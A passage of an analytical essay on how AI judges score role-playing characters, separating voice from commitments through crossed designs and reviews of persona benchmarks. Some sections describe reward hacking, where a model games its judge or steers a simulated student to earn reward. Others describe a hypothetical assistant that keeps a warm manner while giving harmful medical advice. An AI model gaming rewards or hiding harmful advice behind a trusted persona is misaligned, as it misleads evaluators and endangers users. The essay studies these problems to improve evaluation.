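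The resulting scores for values also hardly distinguish the role-playing models. All 16, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek-R1, scored between 79 and 82 out of 100. The models may be equally good at portraying values, but a judge that stays near the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern.

Agreement with annotators can show that a judge is a fair substitute for them on the question they answered and the kind of replies they read, but not that the annotators paid attention to the character's commitments or that the judge reached its ratings for the same reasons. High overall agreement can also hide a serious weakness in the judge. If Tarrant takes the money in 5% of the replies, a judge that misses all of these but is right about the rest still agrees with careful annotators 95% of the time. A tester should therefore report agreement separately for each kind of failure, with enough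 examples of the rare ones.

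## Whether judges follow style or commitments

A judge follows a cue if changing that cue changes its verdict. A tester can check whether a judge relies on Tarrant's voice by changing the voice, keeping her decision and reasons the same, and seeing whether the judge still names her. The tester can check whether it relies on her commitments by changing the decision and keeping the voice. Ditto's role-players scored high on identity but poorly on knowledge. This suggests that a judge can identify a character from responses that show little of what the character knows, but it doesn't show which cues the judge used instead.

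### Why ordinary transcripts can't settle it

In an ordinary transcript, Tarrant's dialect and her refusal to sail in fog appear together. A judge that uses only dialect or only decisions will therefore identify her, and either could score 95%. A higher score or a larger sample of the same kind of text wouldn't show which cue the judge used.

It is hard to determine afterwards which kind of cue identified a speaker. *TVShowGuess* (2022), a test of speaker identification on television scripts, labels the kind of evidence that identifies each speaker, and treats linguistic style and personality as separate kinds. One of its examples of style comes from *The Big Bang Theory*. Someone mocks a man for having to check his relationship agreement before a date, and he replies by comparing such contracts to the US Constitution. The annotators' rationale is that Sheldon uses long, difficult sentences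 and refers to history. (The printed answer is Leonard, presumably by mistake.) But the speaker is also defending a belief about relationships, and the agreement is a plot detail, so a reader who picked Sheldon could have used any of the three cues.

Statistical analysis of a judge's past verdicts can also fail to show whether the judge relied on style. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict how a judge would decide between two answers to a maths problem, using only the words in the answers or the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The paper concludes that both kinds of pattern help to explain the judges' decisions. It also found that verdicts depend on the quality of the model that wrote the answer. If better models have a recognisable way of writing, style would help predict the verdicts even of a judge that checked every calculation.

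### The crossed design

The tester needs replies in which style and commitments point to different characters. One way to get them is to take two characters and write each one's decision in both voices. Edmund Vane, the courteous shipowner who counts every delay in money, pairs well with Tarrant. Both characters should be able to give a sensible answer to the question, such as whether the merchant's ship should leave in tonight's fog.

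| | Tarrant's decision | Vane's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tarrant's voice | "Not in this, mate. Keep your fee. She stays put till there's a buoy to see." | "Aye, get her out, mate. Every hour tied up's good coin gone." |
| Vane's voice | "I must refuse, sir. No fee will move this ship until the buoy is visible." | "By all means, sir. Each hour at the quay costs money, and your fee repays the risk." |

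The candidates must include both Tarrant and Vane, so that a judge that detects Vane's decision can pick him. They must also include unrelated characters, here the chaplain and the deckhand. If the judge often picks one of these, the mixed replies may not be recognisable as either Tarrant or Vane.

The following results are invented. A judge reads 100 replies of each kind, and the table shows how often it names each character.

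| Reply | Tarrant | Vane | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarrant's voice, Tarrant's decision | 95 | 2 | 3 |
| Tarrant's voice, Vane's decision | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Vane's voice, Tarrant's decision | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Vane's voice, Vane's decision | 2 | 95 | 3 |

When style and commitments point to the same persona, the judge is right 95% of the time, and this is the only result an ordinary test would give. When they conflict, 70% of picks match the style, 20% match the commitments and 10% match neither. Changing only the voice of Tarrant's ordinary reply lowers the picks for her from 95% to 20%, while changing only the decision lowers them to 70%. The voice therefore had three times the effect of the decision, 75 points against 25.

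The commitments still had some influence. Suppose the voice multiplies the odds of Tarrant over Vane by S, the decision multiplies them by C, and the two cues work independently. Then

S × C = 95/2 = 47.5 when both point to Tarrant, and

S / C = 70/20 = 3.5 when the voice is hers and the decision is Vane's.

Solving these gives S ≈ 13 and C ≈ 3.7. A judge that ignored commitments would have C = 1. These estimates are rough because they depend on the two replies in the first row for which the judge named Vane. With one such reply instead of two, S would be 18 and C would be 5.2. A tester who wants accurate estimates of the factors therefore needs far more than 100 replies.

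#### Unable to see the decision, or unmoved by it

A judge may follow the voice because it can't work out what the decision implies about the speaker, or because it can but gives the voice more weight. Testing it on replies in a plain voice, such as "No. The fog is too thick, and money makes no difference," would separate these explanations. If the judge names Tarrant for 85 of 100 such replies, it can use her commitments, but her dialect overrides them when it is present. If it names her for 30, it is doing little better than guessing among four candidates. A clearer instruction might help the first judge, but the second probably needs replacing.

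The tester can directly instruct the judge to disregard voice. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* uses a judge prompt with the instruction to focus solely on which persona the content of the response matches. Judging the crossed replies once with a neutral question and once with an instruction like this would show whether the judge can follow it.

With invented characters, the tester can also delete details about speech from the candidate descriptions, so that nothing on the list connects Tarrant with sea slang. Any remaining influence of her voice must then come from the judge's own associations, such as one between harbour pilots and the word "mate".

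How often a judge follows style over commitments depends on how strong the tester makes each cue, so a single percentage can't describe the judge's general reliance on style. A thick dialect paired with a hesitant refusal will favour style, while a trace of dialect paired with a flat refusal will favour commitments. Testers should therefore measure the split using several strengths of each cue and many pairs of characters.

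### Checking that only one thing changed

Rewriting a reply in another voice can easily change its commitments. When Tarrant says that the ship stays put until she can see a buoy, she is refusing absolutely. A model asked to make this courteous might write, "It may be prudent to wait a little, sir." That is only advice, and the speaker might give way for a larger fee. If the judge then picks Vane, the tester will attribute the choice to the change of voice, although the refusal has also weakened.

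Before any judge reads the replies, people have to confirm that each change of voice left the commitments intact. The tester can ask readers who have seen only one version what the speaker decides, why, and whether more money would change the decision. The tester keeps the two versions only if the answers match. Other readers can check the voice by comparing each reply with lines in which each character talks about something unrelated, such as breakfast.

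Voice and content need separate scores, because a model that returned every message unchanged would get a perfect score on a test of content alone. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), a model rewrites users' messages in the style of invented personas, and judges mark whether each rewrite adopted the style and whether it kept the user's intent. Without a persona to imitate, the rewrites kept the intent 99.8% of the time but adopted the style only 3.1% of the time.

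Model judges may not be reliable enough to replace human readers in this check. Some pairs of judges in *PersonaFactory* agreed well, but Cohen's kappa was as low as 0.32 on style and 0.22 on intent in pairs that included the project's main judge. Kappa is often low when nearly every item passes, so the judges may have differed on only a few rewrites. Those few could still matter in a crossed design, because every refusal damaged in rewriting looks like evidence that the judge being tested follows style.

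A fair comparison also requires producing all four kinds of reply in the same way. If the matching replies are originals and the conflicting ones are rewrites, the judge may be reacting to clumsy rewriting. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) avoids this problem in academic prose by having a model write several abstracts from the content of one paper, each in a different style, such as cautious or visionary. A persona tester could likewise have a model write a reply in each voice from the same bare note, such as "refuses to sail before the buoy is visible, whatever the fee".

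### The nearest evidence

Nobody appears to have published a crossed test of this kind on characters. The closest design comes from the evaluation of research ideas, where judges are supposed to ignore style completely.

#### Persuasive language and weak ideas

Earlier benchmarks such as LLMBar tested whether judges resist superficially convincing answers. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) varied presentation and substance separately. They took 600 research ideas from conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, such as by making it grander, wordier or more confident. Others removed the supporting substance or introduced a logical flaw. A few combined weak substance with persuasive language, like the conflicting replies in a crossed persona test.

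Persuasive language may not have been the main reason the judges often failed to score the stronger idea higher. When a strong idea in plain language competed with a weak one in persuasive language, they scored the strong idea higher in 55.4% of pairs. They did no better in a comparison meant to test only whether they recognised stronger substance, where they scored the better idea higher in 50.4% of pairs.

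Both percentages count a tie as a failure, so they can't be compared with the 50% that random guessing would give. The two sets of pairs also differ. The substance test includes pairs of plain and enriched ideas, which may be hard to tell apart, and the versions without substance keep some persuasive presentation. Still, the results fit a judge that struggles to detect substance at least as well as they fit one that detects it but prefers style. In a persona test, plain-voice replies would resolve this ambiguity.

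Ji and colleagues also report a style index of 0.566. The formula compares a restyled version and a simple paraphrase of an idea with a plain version, but the plain version's score cancels out, leaving the average absolute difference between the other two scores. Random variation in scoring would raise this average even if style had no effect. In a persona test, having the judge read some replies twice would show how often its verdicts change by chance.

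Their remedy is a small additional model that identifies the style of the text for the judge and adds a warning not to reward it. With this help, the judges chose the strong idea over the persuasive weak one in 89.9% of pairs, and their score for recognising substance rose to 75.9%. The style index fell only to 0.501, so the warning seems to have improved the judges' recognition of substance much more than it steadied their scores. A persona judge might benefit from a similar note, such as a reminder that the speaker's dialect is not evidence of her values.

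The effect of style on how judges rate ideas is a poor guide to its effect on how they identify speakers. Style may well influence identification more, because dialect is a legitimate clue to who is speaking, while confident wording is no evidence that an idea is good. A judge that relies on style to identify a speaker will usually get the right answer.

#### Personality ratings that change with style

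In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) also used a crossed design to study personality. They gave GPT-5.2 one of six personality instructions (a high level of one of the Big Five traits, or personality left unspecified), one of three roles (chat partner, salesperson or customer) and one of three style instructions (emotional, rational or none). They generated 20 dialogues per language for each of the 54 combinations, which gave 1,080 in English and 1,080 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the personality that GPT-5.2 expressed.

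The style instruction substantially changed ratings of conscientiousness and agreeableness. Ratings of neuroticism depended mostly on the personality instruction, which explained about 93% of the variation in an analysis of personality and role. In the same analysis, the role explained 42% of the variation in ratings of openness and the personality instruction only 25%. An identification test could therefore be more sensitive to style for some characters than for others. If two candidates differ mainly in how conscientious they are, a more rational style could change which one the judge picks. A nervous character might be easier to recognise whatever the style.

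These results show that a judge's assessment of personality changes with the role-player's style instruction, but they don't show that the judge was misled. Nagao and colleagues crossed the instructions without holding the content of the replies fixed. A model told to be rational may also plan more carefully, and a judge would then be right to call it more conscientious.

The ratings also weren't checked against human judgments. Nagao and colleagues compared Gemini with a second judge, o3-mini, but point out that agreement between two models doesn't show how people would read the dialogues. The two judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness, one of the traits that style affected.

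#### Judges that look at the action

A judge can also miss a broken commitment for reasons unrelated to style. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had models play a repeated ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If they don't agree within five rounds, neither gets anything. The researchers prompted each player to be greedy, fair or selfless, and in most conditions the model reasoned privately before acting.

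The researchers took 162 samples of this reasoning and had GPT-4o judge whether it fitted the player's action and whether it fitted the assigned belief. Three of the paper's authors answered the same questions. Of the 88 cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with the majority of these annotators, 70 concerned beliefs. (Another breakdown in the paper gives a higher total, but both count 41 disagreements about the beliefs of responders, the players who accept or reject.)

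GPT-4o matched the majority verdict of the three annotators on 121 of the 162 responder samples (75%), but the correlation between its verdicts and the majority's was only 0.03. The annotators were split two to one in 26 of the 41 disagreements, and in each of those 26 GPT-4o passed reasoning that the majority had failed. In the other 15, it contradicted all three annotators.

Yadav and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's focus on outcomes. For example, a selfless responder accepted an offer but justified the choice only by discussing the proposer's intentions. The annotators objected that the reasoning left out the responder's own selflessness. GPT-4o often passed such cases, apparently because accepting was a valid move.

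This judge gave too much weight to the player's decision, which is part of a commitment, and too little to the reasons behind it. It wasn't following the player's manner of speech. Such a judge might accept a Tarrant who refuses to sail only because the harbour master is watching, and who would take the money on a foggy night with the harbour master away. A crossed design that changes only decisions would miss this weakness, so some replies should keep the decision and change the reason.

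The human verdicts are a weak standard here, though. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the annotators reached at least 0.75 when judging whether reasoning fitted an action, but only 0.26 for proposers' beliefs and 0.38 for responders'. Their agreement about beliefs was lowest, at −0.19, for responders whose prompts had asked them to reason only about the other player's mind. These responders were following instructions when they discussed only the proposer, and the annotators evidently didn't share a rule for judging them.

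Two other features of the experiment make the judge's errors harder to interpret. Every proposer, including the selfless ones, had instructions to maximise its own share, so some incoherent reasoning was almost inevitable. GPT-4o answered both questions about a sample in the same prompt, so judging that the reasoning matched the action may have made it more likely to judge that the reasoning matched the belief. A persona tester can avoid this carry-over by asking the two questions in separate calls.

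#### Impersonation and the choice of topic

Authorship researchers have the reverse problem, because they usually want to identify a writer by style, but a classifier may succeed by recognising the writer's favourite subjects. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes an impersonation study, IMPersona, that dealt with a similar problem through its choice of topics. Models learned to imitate people from their text messages, then chatted with their acquaintances and tried to pass as the real person. Some topics, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, required no personal information, while others, such as a song that puts you in a good mood, were easier for someone who knew the person's life.

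An identification test could use the same division, asking Tarrant some questions that depend on her commitments, such as the merchant's offer, and others that have nothing to do with them. If the judge recognises her equally often on both, it evidently doesn't need her commitments. This avoids the risk of damaging a reply by rewriting it. But it is weaker evidence than a crossed test, because her voice is present throughout and never conflicts with what she decides. A judge could get the same two scores by ignoring her voice on the merchant's offer and relying on it everywhere else.

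### Whether the judge's reasons help

Many judge prompts ask for an explanation, and reading the explanations would take much less work than writing crossed replies. But an explanation usually mentions several cues at once. In *Operation Veja*, Liu, Kumdam and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of dialogues featuring Makise Kurisu, a fictional neuroscientist, and choose the one more in character. In one explanation, the judge rejected a dialogue because of a limit of her knowledge (she isn't known to speak Chinese). It then praised the other for her style (sharp wit), its scientific topic and her attitude to other people (suspicion of strangers).

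Some of the wording in the judge's explanations came from its prompt, which described Kurisu as intellectually curious and socially guarded. The explanations repeatedly praised her "intellectual curiosity" and "guarded" manner. The judge may have found these qualities in the dialogues, or it may have used the prompt's terms to explain a choice it would have made anyway.

A tester can check a judge's explanation by treating it as a prediction. Gemini wrote that the Chinese dialogue was "immediately dismissible". If the language was the reason, translating the dialogue into English should make the judge more likely to choose it. If the judge still rejects it just as firmly, the language wasn't decisive. The tester can do the same with Tarrant by removing whichever cue the judge cites and asking again.

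Judges can also give plausible reasons for opposite readings of the same words. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (Krabbe and Shi, 2026), three judges inferred Myers-Briggs personality types from simulated conversations. One speaker remarked that six months earlier he wouldn't have believed that everyone would have to wear masks. Two judges took this as a sign of Intuition because he was considering a hypothetical, while the third chose Sensing because he was talking about a practical matter in the present.

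This is a single printed example, but the judges disagreed about that dimension throughout. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.02 and 0.16 for their final verdicts on it, depending on which model had written the dialogues. It was 0.69 for the passages they had all cited, but there were only ten. The judges could therefore agree about a few quoted passages and still disagree about the speaker. Intuition and Sensing are vague categories, and a plain refusal of money probably leaves less room for interpretation.

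Manner and substance can conflict even when no tester has arranged it. Another of Krabbe and Shi's speakers criticised someone harshly, which suggested Thinking, and then said an affectionate goodbye, which suggested Feeling. A judge that has to give one label must give more weight to one of these, and readers cannot see that choice if the judge's reason mentions only one.

Crossed replies can be used to check the judge's explanations as well as its picks. In the invented results, the judge named Tarrant for 70 replies in which her voice recommended sailing. If it justified 25 of those picks by her caution in fog, those explanations would be wrong, because the speaker in those replies showed no caution. Such errors would confirm the suspicion, raised by PersonaEval's printed examples, that a judge can cite a character's values without using them to identify the speaker.

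Asking the judge for reasons before its verdict may also change which cue it uses. A prompt that makes the judge list the speaker's decisions first could increase the influence of commitments. That may be worth doing, but the tester then has to use the same prompt for the crossed replies as for the main test, because results from a judge that answers immediately wouldn't apply.

### Voice as part of the character

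A judge that follows style isn't necessarily making a mistake. Walker, Cahn and Whittaker argue in *Improvising Linguistic Style* that linguistic style is a key aspect of character. Their algorithms for computer characters start with a speech act, an abstract description of what an utterance does, and improvise the wording. They separate what a character does from how it speaks, as the crossed design does, but still regard style as part of who the character is.

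Readers of fiction would probably agree. If Tarrant says "I must refuse, sir", she has kept her principle, but a player who meets her in a game will notice at once that her voice is wrong. If the developer wants to know whether players will recognise her, the judge should respond to that change of voice.

Even an ideal judge gives a distinctive dialect a lot of weight when asked to name the speaker. The invented judge's factors of 13 for voice and 3.7 for decisions might be reasonable if Tarrant is the only speaker on the list who uses sea slang.

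A deeper objection to the crossed design is that style and commitments can overlap. If Vane is courteous because he believes a gentleman treats everyone with respect, a response that keeps his decision but calls the merchant "mate" changes his values as well as his style. Nagao and colleagues similarly treat personality as the product of a speaker's traits, role and manner of expression together.

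*From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing models, classes linguistic style and knowledge as superficial aspects of a character, and personality and thought as deeper ones. On this view, a judge that considers only style misses the more important part. But the survey also treats getting the voice right as a basic requirement for role-playing.

The objections to a style-following judge therefore apply much more to testers' claims than to the judge itself. A report that the judge recognised Tarrant in 95% of replies may be true and useful whichever cue the judge used. But if the judge follows style, that result doesn't justify claiming that the role-player kept Tarrant's values in 95% of replies. Where style and values overlap, as with Vane's courtesy, a tester can leave the disputed feature unchanged and vary a decision that clearly reflects values, such as whether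 to take a bribe to put a crew at risk.

### A kind manner with harmful advice

The difference between style and commitments matters most when a broken commitment could hurt someone. Consider a hypothetical health assistant, Wren, whose developer wants it to be warm and to refer people to a doctor when their symptoms call for it. After retraining, Wren is still as warm but tells a user with chest pain that rest and a cup of tea should be enough. A judge that follows style will still recognise Wren, and the reassuring tone might even make the reply seem especially characteristic. Maiya and colleagues designed their misaligned persona to conceal harmful advice in much the same way.

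The invented crossed results show how little such a change might affect an identification score. Suppose that another assistant on the list is curt and habitually tells users not to bother a doctor, and that the judge divides its picks between Wren and this assistant as it did between Tarrant and Vane. Wren's ordinary replies earn the right pick 95% of the time. If one reply in ten keeps the warm manner but adopts the other assistant's advice, the score becomes

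0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%.

If one reply in ten instead keeps Wren's good advice but adopts the curt manner, the score becomes

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5%.

The harmless change lowers the identification score by 7.5 points, while the dangerous change lowers it by only 2.5. A developer who used this score to choose between the two versions of Wren would release the one that gives bad medical advice.

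The change in manner may not be a fault. A warm assistant should perhaps become brief and direct when a user describes chest pain, because a friendly preamble would delay the instruction to call an ambulance. A playful assistant that stops joking with a bereaved user is also showing the concern for people that its persona calls for. A judge that follows style would mark both assistants as out of character.

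The judge still names Wren for 70% of the replies in which only the commitments have changed, and for 20% of those in which only the style has changed. The developer most needs to catch changes in commitments, and the judge misses most of them, so the developer shouldn't use the identification score as a safety check, however well the judge does on ordinary conversations.

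## Tests that examine a character's commitments directly

A tester who wants to know whether Tarrant still refuses to sail in fog can put the merchant's offer to her and record what she does, without anyone having to recognise her from the reply. The tester still has to establish what the right decision is and make sure that the test measures how the role-player behaves in conversation. Researchers have built several such tests, which differ mainly in where the right answer comes from and whether a model still does the scoring.

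### Choosing what the character would do

In *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a situation and four responses, then picks the one a particular character would choose. There are 11 invented characters. Ten have a very high or very low level of one of the Big Five personality traits, and the eleventh is average on all five. Each has a description, a set of values, some typical patterns of behaviour and 1,000 first-person memories, which a Claude model wrote. All the characters face the same 64 situations. For each pair of character and situation, three models drafted responses, and a team of four experts chose, edited or rewrote one as the right answer. They dropped 31 unsuitable pairs, which left 673 items.

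The model under test gets the character's number and occupation, the situation, the four responses and a selection of the memories. It isn't given the description, the values or the trait scores, so it has to infer what the character is like from the memories.

The three wrong responses are the right answers for other characters in the same situation, so a model can't eliminate them by topic or setting. In the printed example, every response is to file the same complaint about an injustice in the community, so the action alone doesn't identify the right one. The character is very introverted, fairly conscientious and polite but distant. In the right response, the character prepares beforehand and acts alone. One of the wrong responses involves recruiting allies, and the other two involve moralising and assigning blame.

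The experts also cited the concise wording of the right response, so manner can still help identify it. Two results suggest that surface cues don't explain most of the scores. Without any memories, the 16 models scored between 24.5% and 29.1%, close to the chance level of 25%, so they could infer little from the responses and the occupation alone. The memories also helped about as much after a program had broken them into short factual entries. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 64.9% with the original narratives and 64.5% with the facts. A list of facts should lose most of the narrator's voice, so the model probably wasn't just matching the voice of the memories to that of a response.

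Peng and colleagues also changed which memories the models received on 176 of the items.

| Memories supplied | Average accuracy of 16 models |
|---|---|
| The character's own, chosen for this situation | 42.6% |
| The character's own, chosen for another situation at the same stage of life | 37.1% |
| The character's own, chosen at random | 36.7% |
| Another character's, chosen for this situation | 23.5% |

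The models benefited from the right person's memories, even those about a different subject, but not from another person's memories about the right subject. This suggests that the models used the memories as evidence of personality.

Four psychology undergraduates did better than any model, averaging 80.8% on 150 items with the same memories the models received. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64.0% on those items, and the average for all 16 models was 43.0%. This comparison is fairer than the one in PersonaEval, where people and models answered different items. However, the students could compare responses across items and the models could not. When Gemini received the hidden profile along with the memories, it scored 77.7% on the full set. Much of its difficulty therefore lies in inferring the personality, but even with the profile, its answers differed from the experts' on more than a fifth of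 the items.

Familiarity doesn't seem to have helped the Gemini models under test much, although Gemini models had drafted 497 of the 673 right answers. Their average lead over the other models was 18.0 points on items that other models had drafted and 3.7 points larger on those that Gemini models had drafted, a difference that could be chance.

Accuracy varied widely between characters. With memories, the models chose correctly 57.9% of the time for the highly conscientious character, but only 28.1% for the careless one and 28.3% for the one with very low openness, both barely above chance. Assistants usually display conscientiousness and openness, so the models may be defaulting to their usual behavior. With only 11 characters, though, it is hard to separate the effect of a trait from the peculiarities of one character.

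The main weakness, which all response-selection tests share, is that a model may pick Tarrant's refusal from a list but still have her sail when it writes her part. A tester could let the model write freely and match its reply to one of the four responses, but the matching would usually require a judge.

### Scoring each sentence

A free-form reply can stay in character for most of its length and then break one of the character's commitments in the last line. In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) try to catch this by splitting the reply into sentences. GPT-4o scores each sentence from 1 to 5 on one personality trait, and the researchers discard sentences that reveal nothing about the trait. They calculate three measures, which they call atomic because they start from the smallest units of the reply.

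Suppose Tarrant's description calls for a high level of caution. She refuses the merchant in four sentences that each score 5, then adds, "For triple, mind, I'd chance it," which scores 1. The average is 4.2, well within the top third of the scale, so a test that used the average would pass the reply.

- *Atomic accuracy* is the share of sentences that fall in the right third of the scale, here 4/5 = 0.8.
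- *Internal consistency* is 1 − 2 × SD/(max − min), where SD is the standard deviation of the sentence scores and max and min are the ends of the scale. Here the SD is 1.6, so the result is 1 − 3.2/4 = 0.2.
- *Retest consistency* compares replies to the same prompt. It uses the earth mover's distance, the smallest average movement of scores that would turn one reply's distribution into the other's. If every sentence in a second reply scores 5, one-fifth of the scores have to move four points, a distance of 0.8. On a scale from −1 to 1, the result is 1 − 2 × 0.8/4 = 0.6.

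Atomic accuracy only partly solves the problem of averaging. If Tarrant refuses the money in 19 sentences and accepts it in one, atomic accuracy is still 0.95. Internal consistency falls further, to 0.56, but it doesn't measure direction, so it would be a perfect 1 if Tarrant accepted the money in every sentence. For a commitment that the character must never break, the tester should look at the worst sentence as well as the average.

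A judge can also misread a sentence out of context. "Take your money and drown the lot of us, shall I?" is a refusal, but a judge that sees only that sentence might miss the sarcasm. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that scoring by sentence can lose context, and intend it as a supplement to scoring the whole reply.

They tested 12 models, all now old, on personas with a high, neutral or low level of each of the Big Five traits. "High" here means open, conscientious, extroverted, agreeable or emotionally stable. The table gives GPT-4o's average atomic accuracy.

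| Level of the trait | Interview | Essay | Social media post |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Low | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The interview questions name the trait or something close to it, which probably reminds the model which trait to show. The close-minded persona scored 0.79 in the interview but 0.23 in social media posts, so a tester who used only the interview would have greatly overestimated how well the model kept to the persona.

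To check GPT-4o's scores, six people read pairs of sentences that it had scored differently and chose the one that showed more of the trait. Their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (Kendall's τ was between 0.67 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). But GPT-4o was scoring its own writing, and the ranking task didn't test the boundaries between the thirds, which atomic accuracy depends on. If GPT-4o gives a 4 to sentences that people would call neutral, the neutral personas will look worse than they are.

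Atomic accuracy and retest consistency correlated at 0.91 and 0.98 with the corresponding older measures, which give each reply a single score, so the old and new versions would usually rank models similarly. Internal consistency correlated with the older measures at only about 0.4, so it adds the most new information.

### Checking a conversation and training on the result

Abdulhai and colleagues apply a similar idea to the lines of a conversation. They score how well the lines fit the persona's description, whether they agree with earlier lines, and whether answers to belief questions stay stable. These scores can differ greatly. In open-ended conversation, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.99 for agreement with its earlier lines, 0.75 for stable beliefs and 0.62 for fit with the description, so it hardly ever contradicted itself but often departed from its assigned persona.

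The judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, was least reliable on beliefs, the measure closest to commitments. Depending on the kind of conversation, it agreed with people on 90% to 94% of verdicts about contradictions between lines and 75% to 90% of verdicts about fit with the description. For beliefs, agreement was 72% in teaching conversations and 78% in simulated therapy, but only 50% in open-ended conversation, which is very poor for yes-or-no verdicts. People also found the task hard, and agreed with one another on 71% to 75% of verdicts.

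The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using fit with the description as the reward. The model writes a line, the judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring lines more likely. The score rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% in teaching and 37.6% in therapy. These must be relative increases, since adding 58.5 percentage points to a score of 0.62 would take it above 1. If they are measured from the untrained model's average scores in the earlier comparison, the trained model scored about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90.

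#### What the model learns from the judge

These gains are hard to interpret because the reward and the reported result are the same measure. A model can raise its score by playing the character better or just by producing the kinds of lines the judge tends to pass. Suppose the judge passes 90% of the lines in which Tarrant responds to the merchant in her own way, and 99% of those in which she repeats something from her description. As with a reward for being recognised, training could then teach the role-player to mention the fog in every answer. Lines with almost no content would also score well, because they wouldn't conflict with the description.

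The measure also counts any change as a fault. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that people change their minds, and that their method may penalise a justified shift in tone or opinion. They wanted, among other things, to stop simulated patients from recovering after a few kind words. But a patient who could never improve might get a perfect score, and would also be a poor partner for training a therapist.

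They cite an example of such exploitation from earlier research, in which a model being trained as a teacher learned to get its simulated student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach. This earned the model a higher reward without it learning to teach the original student. The model exploited a weakness in the student's persona. When the reward is a judge's verdict, a model can exploit the judge instead, and training will magnify errors in judging that would hardly matter in an occasional evaluation.

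A different kind of test would be more convincing. The tester could leave the belief questions out of the reward and see whether those scores still rise, use a judge from another model family, or offer Tarrant the double fee and count her refusals. The researchers had people assess ten conversations from the trained model and report that this supported the gain, but ten is a small sample. They suggest rewarding all three measures together, which would make some tricks harder, such as writing lines that each pass but contradict earlier ones. It wouldn't help with an error that all three measures share, such as a judge that excuses Tarrant's decision because of her dialect.

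### Separate scores for knowledge and voice

Training can favour voice over commitments even when no judge supplies the reward. *RoleMRC* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained role-players partly on pairs of answers, one in the character's voice and one plain, with the first marked as better. GPT-4 Turbo then gave separate yes-or-no verdicts on style and on whether the role-player kept to its character's range of knowledge. After this training, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters passed 97.0% of the style checks, up from about 70%, but only 74.7% of the knowledge checks. The gain in style seems to come from training on pairs that differed mainly in voice.

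An average of the two scores, about 86%, would have hidden this difference. Even the separate scores don't show how many replies were right in both respects, because the two checks used different items. The style check also covered whether the role-player slipped into narrating the scene, so part of the 97% may have little to do with how the character talks.

The weak point of the knowledge check is its answer key. To find a question outside a character's knowledge, a program searched a large collection of reading-comprehension questions for the one least similar to the character's profile. For an invented local business owner, the search returned a question about how to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius. The role-player is supposed to say that it doesn't know, but plenty of business owners can convert temperatures. A character may know the answer to a question even if its wording is very different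 from their profile. Ditto's question to Edward III about the war in Afghanistan is more reliable, because no medieval king could have answered it.

### Where self-reports, choices and conversation disagree

The tests so far need a description or an answer key. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates personas that have neither. Developers sometimes have a model simulate an ordinary user from one chat log, and nobody knows what that user was really like. The method compares what the persona says about itself with what it does.

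The persona rates itself on six traits, including assertiveness and respectfulness, answering the questionnaire five times. It then chooses among fixed actions in 30 everyday situations. Each action has a score, so this part needs no judge. Finally, the persona answers 18 open questions. A judge scores the answers, with instructions to consider only concrete behaviour and ignore vivid writing and length. The consistency score is the correlation between the self-ratings and the behaviour.

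| Source of the personas | Self-report and choices | Self-report and open answers |
|---|---|---|
| 75 public figures and fictional characters | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| WildChat logs | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| LMSYS logs | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Choices agreed with the self-reports better than open answers did, for every trait and every source. Errors by the judge may explain the gap, or the personas may express themselves less clearly in free text.

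Correlation also overstates the agreement. Suppose a persona rates itself 5, 4 and 3 on three traits, and its behaviour is scored 3, 2.5 and 2. The correlation is 1, although the behaviour scores are well below the self-ratings on every trait. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report Lin's concordance, which is lower when the two sets of scores differ in level and would be about 0.22 in this example. For the open answers, the concordance was 0.59, 0.49 and 0.42, clearly below the correlations.

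A persona's behaviour can also match its self-report when both misrepresent the character. Members of the public had voted on the personalities of the 75 well-known personas. When the role-player's prompt contained only transcripts of the persona's words, its behaviour correlated with its self-report at 0.65 to 0.78, depending on the model, but with the public votes at only 0.47 to 0.55. Part of the gap may come from the votes, which are a rough standard. But the same model produces both the self-report and the behaviour, so if it wrongly portrays Tarrant as greedy, she may describe herself as greedy, take the money and get an excellent score. The method is safer for comparing ways of describing a persona to a model, since it ranked five of them in the same order as the public votes did.

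#### Identification without a voice

Zhang and colleagues also ran an identification test that style could not affect. For each of the 75 personas, they checked which of the 75 self-reports best matched the persona's choices in the 30 situations. The best match was the persona's own self-report 15% of the time, compared with 1.3% by chance. On average, the persona's own self-report matched its choices better than about 86% of the others did. With three distractors drawn at random from the same set, accuracy would be at least about 60%.

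The role-player only chose among prewritten actions, so dialect and catchphrases could not reveal its persona. The result shows that choices alone can reveal a fair amount about which persona a model is playing. For the reason given above, it does not show that the choices are right for the persona.

#### The same persona in different tasks

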